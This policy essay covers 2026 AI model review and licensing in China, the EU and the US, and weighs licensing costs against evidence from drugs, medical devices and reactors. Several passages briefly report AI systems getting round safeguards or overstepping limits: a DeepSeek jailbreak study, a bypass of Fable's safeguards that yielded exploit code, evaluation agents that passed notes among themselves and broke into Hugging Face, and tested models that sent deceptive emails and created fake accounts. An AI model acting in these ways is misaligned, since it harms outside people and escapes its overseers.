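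One outside test suggests that passing China's review is weak evidence that a model resists serious misuse. DeepSeek has filed its services in China, but in September 2025 CAISI reported that the company's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The gap is large even allowing for the test's limits. CAISI ran downloaded copies of the model without the public service's filters, and it is part of the US government, which competes with China over AI. The test also came before the current standard took effect, though Chinese requirements from February 2024 covered much the same ground.

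Nobody can measure the effect of the high-risk rules in Europe because they do not apply yet. The model rules have a short record. More than 30 companies had still not published a proper training-data summary a year after the duty began, which suggests that some developers ignore a rule until they can be punished for breaking it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the Commission's powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The publicly known action in that period has been mostly requests for information. The Commission also has political reasons for caution, since President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law.

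Enforcement also depends on authorities learning of problems. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. The report also says that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had given the Commission a contact point for their market inspectors. Those national inspectors will have to check most of the hiring, credit and education systems that come under the Act in December 2027.

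## Government review of new models in the United States in 2026

American officials also reviewed new models in 2026, though they had no law like China's or Europe's. They used voluntary agreements, an executive order, an export rule and private requests. By July they had forced Anthropic to switch off two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the full release of another.

### From Mythos to the June order

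In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but voluntarily limited access to selected partners, so that they could repair their software before anyone could use such a model to attack it. The model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

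Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government because it had resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use. In February the Department of War had labelled it a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Critics later cited this dispute when they questioned why the government had acted against Anthropic's models.

On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024, which CAISI had since renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can test models before and after release, including in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models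 with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases.

Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order, and some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". An early draft would have made review compulsory. By late May the draft made review voluntary, and the White House had invited AI executives to watch the president sign it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the order overnight. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90.

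### The terms of the order

The official text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified set of benchmarks for a model's hacking ability, with a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework with three parts:

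1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. It can work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The benchmarks measure only hacking, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens could fall outside the order. The section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court.

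The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) pointed out. Some news reports instead described them as a period before public release. If a company used the full 30 days and then spent 13 days with partners, as OpenAI did that summer, the public would wait 43 days.

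The statement about licensing only prevents this section of the order from being the legal basis for a licensing system. It does not stop officials from using a different law, as the Commerce Department did ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check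 users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

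Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, the Amazon report showed a flaw in the safeguards without showing that the flaw allowed anything especially dangerous. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the government's concern, so Anthropic could not answer a specific charge.

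The letter was an "is informed" notice, by which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used these notices for sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on exports for military intelligence use in a listed group of countries, and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

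Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that these authorities were enough. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national. The larger question is whether a company exports a model by answering prompts. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department has traditionally understood a release as handing over something like source code, and Fable users never see the model's code or weights. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

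The department could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the first model's answers, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The essay's counterexample is ordinary software. Engineers can, with much work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rule on foreigners in the United States exempts that version. This is a good argument, though no court has tested it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

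Anthropic did not wait for a court either. It complied, negotiated, and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. The classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a list of about 100 approved companies and federal agencies, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

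### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the talks said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

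OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 organisations. It sent the government their names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the strongest version found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, and OpenAI rated it below its "critical" threshold for hacking. The company said government control of access should not become the "long-term default".

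CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July OpenAI announced that the model would be available to everyone on 9 July. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's part in the talks two weeks earlier, when he wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios' source.

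Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the discussions but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review made the model safer. The published record on Fable is better because Anthropic explained what it had changed and the change's drawbacks for users.

### The unpublished framework

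On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but it would not reveal the contents. Officials went through it the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported. What the public knows comes from people who were briefed:

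- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It leaves out open-weight models.
- Developers submit a model for up to 30 days, in a version as close to launch as possible.
- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
- The model stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and the developer's own staff have limited use of it.

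The last item could matter a good deal, because the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let a company use an unreleased model internally. But the framework applies only when the model is nearly finished. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents being used to evaluate an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partial exploits and divided the work. A review just before launch would probably come too late to prevent something like this.

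Leaving open-weight models out of a safety review is a strange choice, because developers cannot recall them after release. The government may have left them out because the leading open models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to submit them.

A month later, companies still did not know how to start the process, who would examine their models or what counted as a covered model. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". On the same day, 9 September, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, organised the letter, and the signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative free-market group, to Public Citizen, a left-leaning consumer group. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold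 some parts, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and procedures.

They were right to separate the benchmark questions from the review procedure. Publishing the questions could help a developer train its model to score below the threshold, or show an attacker what the government fears most. Publishing who decides, how long they have and how a company can object would not create either risk. Smaller laboratories complained that only a handful of companies had heard the rules explained. Developers of open models worried that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

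### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that it recommends for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

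1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

None of the four layers requires a company to show a model to the government or delay a release. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and the accord's text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. Some of the companies were already taking such steps or had promised to.

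The companies agreed on deadlines for the accord at a meeting on 3 December. They are to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have the board committee meet by the January date. The auditors could start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against. The companies will presumably choose and pay the auditors, the arrangement that worked badly for breast implants and Gujarat's factories.

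### Whether this amounted to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. It says the government sets the standards and decides who gets a model early and when the public gets it, without authority from Congress. The article concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly warns that the government could secretly use the same power for other ends. For example, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee.

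Some people on the right also call the arrangement licensing. Dean Ball, who had left the White House by then, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, and Thierer of the R Street Institute described "de facto licensing" conducted behind closed doors. The administration responds that companies take part voluntarily and decide for themselves when to release their models. The legal basis for every step but one supports this response.

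| Step | Legal basis | What the company could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI agreements, 5 May | Voluntary agreements | Release a model whatever the findings |
| Executive order, 2 June | The president's authority over federal agencies | Stay out |
| Export controls, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Comply, apply for a licence or sue |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June | None; it was a request | Refuse, and risk an order like Anthropic's |
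| Framework, August | The June order | Stay out |
| Accord, 29 September | None | Withdraw |

For 18 days Anthropic was legally required to have a licence, which the government could refuse. OpenAI faced only a request, but it came less than two weeks after a competitor lost its best models. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, was asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. He replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order's pathway, S&P Global (2026) reported. Complying with a request backed by that warning is not voluntary in any useful sense. "Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of June and early July, though a licensing system would normally also have an application, a test and a decision.

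The informal system was fast. Officials imposed the export controls three days after the models' release, without a review by other departments, which Kessler said the law did not require. GPT-5.6 went from preview to full release in 13 days. OpenAI had been discussing it with officials since before 12 June, so the process took at least 27 days, still much less than the FDA's six to ten months. But both companies had strong reasons to cooperate and could send their own engineers to help. The government might be slower if it had to review five models at once and a developer fought every request.

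Consistency was much worse. On 22 June, with Anthropic's models still offline, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). One benchmark does not show which model was more dangerous, and the Amazon report concerned Fable's safeguards, which OpenAI's model did not share. But the controls also covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, and nobody has explained why that model needed a licence when OpenAI's did not.

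Early cooperation did not protect Anthropic, either. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers judged both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate. Kessler told the House committee that CAISI carries out the government's own assessments, but the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing, so outsiders could not compare those assessments with Anthropic's account.

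The evidence of deliberate abuse is only circumstantial. Anthropic's quarrel with the Department of War and reports of personality clashes suggest a motive for singling it out. But two weeks later officials also limited GPT-5.6, whose developer was on better terms with the White House, which suggests they were not targeting Anthropic. They may have been improvising. Without published criteria, a company that thinks it was treated worse than a competitor has no standard to cite, and an honest official has no way to prove the treatment was fair.

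It is also unclear whether review prevented any harm, because nobody knows what would have happened if both companies had released their models as planned. Clearance did not prove that the models would behave well. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and the strongest version of GPT-5.6 with internet access and without key safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake accounts on the software site GitHub. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, and the public versions have safeguards that the tested versions lacked.

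The events of June also did not test a licensing statute, which could supply the published criteria, deadlines, hearings and appeals that were missing, but might then be slower. A future secretary might still argue that the FRONTIER Act's limits on other federal powers did not cover a similar letter, because Lutnick's stated reason was foreign military intelligence. The bill also has no obvious remedy for a company that gives in to a private request. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model, whichever law officials use. That would cover letters like Lutnick's and at least make private requests public.

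## What review costs, and how it affects competition and open models

Anthropic could not sell its two newest models for 18 days in June 2026. Waits like that are the most visible cost of review. Companies also pay to prepare their applications. Some products never appear because their makers expect approval to cost more than the products would earn. The burden is heavier for small companies, since much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. Economists have tried to measure these costs for drugs, medical devices and reactors.

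### New drugs after 1962

The best-known estimate concerns the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) fitted a simple model to the years 1948 to 1962, predicting new drugs mainly from the size of the market. The model implied that companies would have introduced about 41 a year after 1962 if the law had not changed, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap of 25 a year to the law. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing drugs than they saved on useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

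The model rests on 15 years of data and leaves out the supply of scientific ideas, so it counts the effects of any other change after 1962 as effects of the law. Chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries, and the thalidomide disaster could have made companies and doctors more cautious even without new rules. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) used Britain as a comparison because it had a similar drug industry and much lighter rules until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Dividing six by three leaves a factor of about two for American regulation. The paper's fuller estimates put it between 1.8 and 2.3, which is more than a third of the total rise in the cost of a new drug.

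That is still a large effect, but much less than all of it. Danzon and Keuffel's review of this literature, *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (2014), adds that Peltzman may have understated the law's benefits as well as overstated its costs. The number of new drugs eventually recovered. *A year in pharmacology* gives an average of 43 approvals a year for the decade to 2022, about the same as before 1962. But the cost of each approved drug, including failures and the cost of capital, rose from $138 million in the 1970s to about $1.3 billion by 2005, and nobody has worked out how much of that increase is due to regulation.

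### What approval prevented

Thalidomide, a sleeping pill, caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe, according to *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative*. The United States largely escaped, even though a 1938 law then let a company sell a drug if the FDA did not object in time. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer handling the application, kept asking the maker for better evidence until news of the birth defects arrived from Europe.

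The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide, and argues that it would probably have approved the drug in the end. It quotes two drug researchers who think that even the 1962 rules would not have kept it out. Nobody can prove this, but the delay clearly helped keep the drug off the American market, because the danger became apparent in European patients while American officials were still reviewing the application. AI models usually go on sale in most countries on the same day, so a month's delay alone would not let reviewers learn from harm to users elsewhere, and they would have to find the problem themselves. OpenAI's proposal would let a company release its model if CAISI misses a deadline. The 1938 law had much the same default, and it kept thalidomide out because one official was stubborn.

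Peltzman's estimate of a loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax can't show whether the drug system is worth its cost, because the paper measures only effectiveness, not safety. Preventing one disaster like thalidomide could outweigh many years of that loss.

Approval can also help companies sell by giving buyers a reason to trust a new product. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tested this on heart stents, the small tubes that hold blocked arteries open. They explain on an LSE blog that a maker needed a large randomised trial to sell a stent in the United States, but in Europe could often use laboratory tests or a small trial with no control group. They estimated how doctors' choices changed as evidence accumulated. In their model, the US level of testing was indistinguishable from the level that would maximise the total benefit to buyers and sellers,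 and Europe would have gained from more testing. Their 2015 working paper of the same title put that gain at 20% and found that without information from testing, fear of the risks would severely limit the use of stents.

The effect is probably smaller for general chatbots, since hundreds of millions of people already use them without any regulator's approval. It might be larger for hospitals and banks, which have more to lose from a bad product and more trouble judging whether a product is good.

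### Medical devices and small firms

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young medical device companies on what the FDA's rules cost them. The companies reported an average of $24 million and ten months of delay for a moderate-risk device, and $75 million for a high-risk one. Companies that dislike the rules may have overstated their costs.

Rogers's own evidence comes from cases where the FDA moved a type of device, such as soft contact lenses, into a lower risk class. The paper compares these devices with similar ones whose class did not change. After a move from the high-risk class to the middle one, patents and FDA submissions rose by 140 to 315%, and the number of companies entering the field for the first time rose by 600%. Smaller and less experienced firms gained most. These are increases from a low base. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the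 Innovators”*, notes that an earlier draft of Rogers's paper reported that new devices of each type rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5.

Serious injuries did not rise significantly after that change, and they fell when the FDA moved devices from the middle class to the lowest, apparently because makers lost a legal defence against lawsuits and took more care. But easing the rules early, while people were still discovering how a device could fail, raised the risk. Frontier AI is at that early stage, and a developer could not pay the damages from a catastrophe, so Rogers's result is a better argument for relaxing AI rules later than for never having them.

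The first company to seek approval for a new kind of product can also pay more. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval than the next one. The delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that this makes small companies less likely to go first. Clear guidance from the regulator would help, but an AI regulator would have little to offer at the beginning.

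### Reactors

Nuclear licensing became much slower around 1971, when a court ordered the regulator to write its own environmental assessments. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) found that construction permits issued before the ruling had taken an average of 14 months. Applications pending at the time took 40 months, and later ones took 33. Reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling was not the only cause. In the late 1970s, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that each month of licensing delay cost $8.9 million. At that rate, the increase from 14 to 33 months added about $170 million to the cost of each reactor.

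Longer reviews may have made nuclear reactors somewhat safer. Benson found that a reactor whose operating licence took 10% longer to review later reported about 4% fewer low-level incidents. He accounted for the reactor's age and technical features, but says the comparison does not prove that the longer review was the cause. It also provides little evidence about major accidents, which are too rare to count this way.

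The larger question is how much regulation added to the cost of building the plants. *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices*, an MIT study based on a survey of utilities, attributes half of construction delays, an average of 15 months, to redesigns and rework that the regulator required. The utilities had an incentive to blame the regulator. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that regulation adds cost mainly through the designs themselves, and cites a European reactor with two containment systems and four independent backup cooling systems.

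*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes only part of the rise in construction costs to safety rules. Indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. These expenses rose partly because builders had to keep changing designs to meet new safety requirements, but also because of poor planning and low productivity on site. The cost of the containment building had more than doubled by 2017, which the paper also attributes only partly to safety rules.

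Changing the rules during construction seems to have been especially harmful. An AI regulator could avoid some of this harm by agreeing on requirements while the model is still in training, as Salvador proposes, and changing them later only for a serious new danger.

### What a licence might cost an AI developer

Good estimates of the cost of reviewing AI systems are scarce. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its planned rules would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it. Those figures are for systems such as a program that ranks job applicants, and are almost no help in estimating the cost for a frontier model.

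If the hypothetical laboratory spent $50 million a year on the staff, tests and outside evaluators that a licence requires, and paid $17 million as its share of the regulator's budget, the total of $67 million would be 0.8% of its $8 billion in revenue. Both figures are guesses, but the total is close to the $75 million that device makers reported for one high-risk product. At the prices assumed earlier, a newcomer would spend about $160 million on computing for a model that just reaches 10^26 operations, so the same $67 million would add over 40% to its computing bill before it had any customers.

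Besides the cost of paperwork, the laboratory would lose sales while it waited. If a new model would raise its sales by a fifth, each day of delay would lose it about $4.4 million, and 30 days about $130 million. The model in the earlier example was worth $20 billion a year to its users, so a 30-day wait would also cost them $1.6 billion. If the disaster that the review is meant to prevent would cost $10 trillion, the wait is worth that $1.6 billion when the review cuts the chance of the disaster by more than about 1 in 6,000. Someone who thinks the model's risk is 1 in 100,000 should therefore object to the delay, while someone who thinks it is 1 in 100 should want a much longer one if reviewers would find anything in the extra time.

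### A month out of a three-month lead

The most common fear is that waiting for review would let competitors catch up. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. A 30-day review would use up a third of that lead. Estimates of the lead vary with the measure, however. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the same family of benchmark scores and finds gaps of roughly 2 to 3.5 months, while Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* reports 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see and train on.

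| Estimate | Lead of closed models | Share used by a 30-day review | Share used by a six-month review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2 to 3.5 months | 29 to 50% | All of it |
| Raschka | 3 months | 33% | All of it |
| Epoch AI | 4 months | 25% | All of it |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 10 to 13% | 60 to 75% |

A review as long as the FDA's would be hard to defend on most of these estimates. A 30-day review would be a real burden but a bearable one, because the laboratory's engineers can start on the next model while officials examine this one, which the table doesn't take into account. The company would stay one month behind where it would have been, rather than falling another month behind with each model. American competitors would face the same wait. Foreign developers that train their models partly on the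 answers of American ones would also have to wait a little longer for those answers.

Leading developers also hold models back without being told to. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. If a company is going to spend a month testing anyway, and the regulator works alongside it, compulsory review may add only a few days. But a company can end a voluntary delay when it chooses, and it may do so sooner if a competitor is about to release something better.

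### Models that anyone can download

Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, a licence for one has to do nearly all its work before release. Besides advance notice to the regulator, it could require the developer to:

- test the model after deliberately training away its refusals, since some users will do that within days;
- offer it through the company's own servers for a few months first, so that faults appear while the company can still switch it off;
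- leave the most dangerous technical material, such as work on enhancing pathogens, out of the training data, which is harder for a user to undo than a refusal.

The regulator should also consider what a new model would add to those already available. If an equally capable model has been on the internet for six months, refusing this one protects hardly anybody. A developer could exploit this rule by always releasing its models after a competitor's, but without the rule the regulator would punish companies for harm they cannot cause.

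Companies that host open-weight models have some control over their use that the developers lack. A cloud company that runs such a model for its customers could monitor them for misuse, keep records of the largest users, report incidents, and stop serving the model when ordered to. A site that distributes the files, such as Hugging Face, could refuse very large models that have not been reviewed and remove versions that advertise their lack of safeguards. Hugging Face holds more than a million models and cannot examine them all, so it would have to rely on uploaders' descriptions, which could be false.

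Many open-weight models come from abroad. The newsletter Technically reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by March 2026, and that 70% of developers who adapted an existing model since late 2023 had started from Qwen. Raschka estimated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, twice as far behind as the best Chinese one. A licence that applied only to American developers would therefore slow the companies already trailing in open-weight models, without restricting the leading models.

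Those models can be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. An American licensing requirement would not have prevented the model's release. Browser makers could reduce this danger by sending out fixes faster, a defence that works whichever country a model comes from.

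Rules for the companies that host models are the more promising part of an open-weight licence, because they can apply to both American and foreign models. Most businesses would rather rent a very large model from a cloud company than run one themselves, so a rule that covered the main hosts would cover much of the commercial use. It would do little to stop a determined criminal who has a private copy.

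### Whether licensing protects large companies

Critics have said since 2023 that licensing would mainly help the companies that asked for it. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, warned that year of a cartel of government-approved AI vendors. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open models, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation. All three had a stake in the outcome, since Andreessen and Ng invest in start-ups and Meta was giving its models away. But the device evidence suggests they had a point about newcomers. CSIS also found that the state bills that became law were modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice. Such a law costs an established developer little, while a newcomer has to set up the same practices from scratch.

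The usual way to protect smaller companies is to set the threshold for review high. That exempts almost every start-up, but not the few that matter most here, which are trying to build a frontier model with borrowed money. Scaling fees to size would help them. If each company paid 0.2% of its revenue, a laboratory with $8 billion in revenue would pay $16 million and a newcomer with $20 million would pay $40,000. Since 1992 the FDA has charged drug companies fees and promised decisions by set dates, and Congress later cut the fees for smaller firms. Danzon and Keuffel cite research that found a company's characteristics affected how long its review took before 1992, but not afterwards.

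Review fees do not cover the company's own tests, which are probably the larger expense for a newcomer. The government could lend small developers its test environments and publish worked examples of acceptable applications. It should not lower the safety standard for them, because a developer's lack of money does not make a dangerous model safer.

Deadlines protect companies from endless delay, but they can make approvals less safe. The average FDA review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadline, and that these drugs had more safety problems later. MM+M reported figures from an earlier version of this research: 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had serious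 safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others. Harder cases may take longer to review, which would explain part of the difference.

Faster drug review seems to have been worthwhile overall. Danzon and Keuffel describe a study that found more serious side effects among drugs reviewed quickly, but estimated that this harm offset only about 8% of the life-years gained from getting the drugs sooner. An AI regulator should have a deadline, with a limited extension of the kind Khan suggests, and enough staff to finish most reviews early.

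### Whether developers or customers would go abroad

American drug companies responded to the 1962 law by launching more drugs abroad first. Danzon and Keuffel report that between the early 1960s and early 1970s, a growing share of drugs discovered in the United States went on sale in Britain before they did at home. By the 1990s, the United States had caught up with the main European markets in launching important drugs and may have moved ahead, partly because of faster American reviews and European price controls. Companies will accept a good deal of regulation to sell in the largest market.

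An AI law that applied to anyone selling in the United States would give developers little reason to move, because they would need the same approval even if they were based in Toronto or Dubai. A training licence would be easier to avoid, since a company could train its model in another country that welcomed the investment. The law could still require the finished model to pass review before Americans used it, but American officials would have lost the chance to check the data centre's security.

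Customers can leave more easily than developers can. In August five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, told the administration that its unpredictable treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI would push businesses towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University replies in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) that price and the freedom to adapt a downloaded model matter more. DoorDash, for instance, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to cheaper Chinese models. Bresnick agrees that erratic regulation makes the problem worse, but adds that China is unpredictable too, since its officials may be considering whether to deny foreigners its best models. Published criteria would address much of the senators' complaint.

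Some customers would still switch to avoid a wait, and an estimate of review's effects should include what they use instead. Mulligan (2021) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that when the FDA has not yet approved a treatment, many people use something outside its authority that may be neither safe nor effective. Similarly, if a hospital switches to an unreviewed foreign model because review delays an American one by a month, the review has made that hospital less safe.

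If AI regulators accepted one another's test results, developers would spend less to sell in several countries. The FDA historically would not accept foreign trials as proof, which Grabowski and colleagues thought helped explain why British firms so often licensed their drugs to American ones instead of seeking approval themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI and the EU's AI Office could each test different abilities of the same model and share the findings, under rules to protect the developer's secrets. Each government should still decide for itself whether to approve a model, because otherwise developers would apply to whichever government was most lenient.
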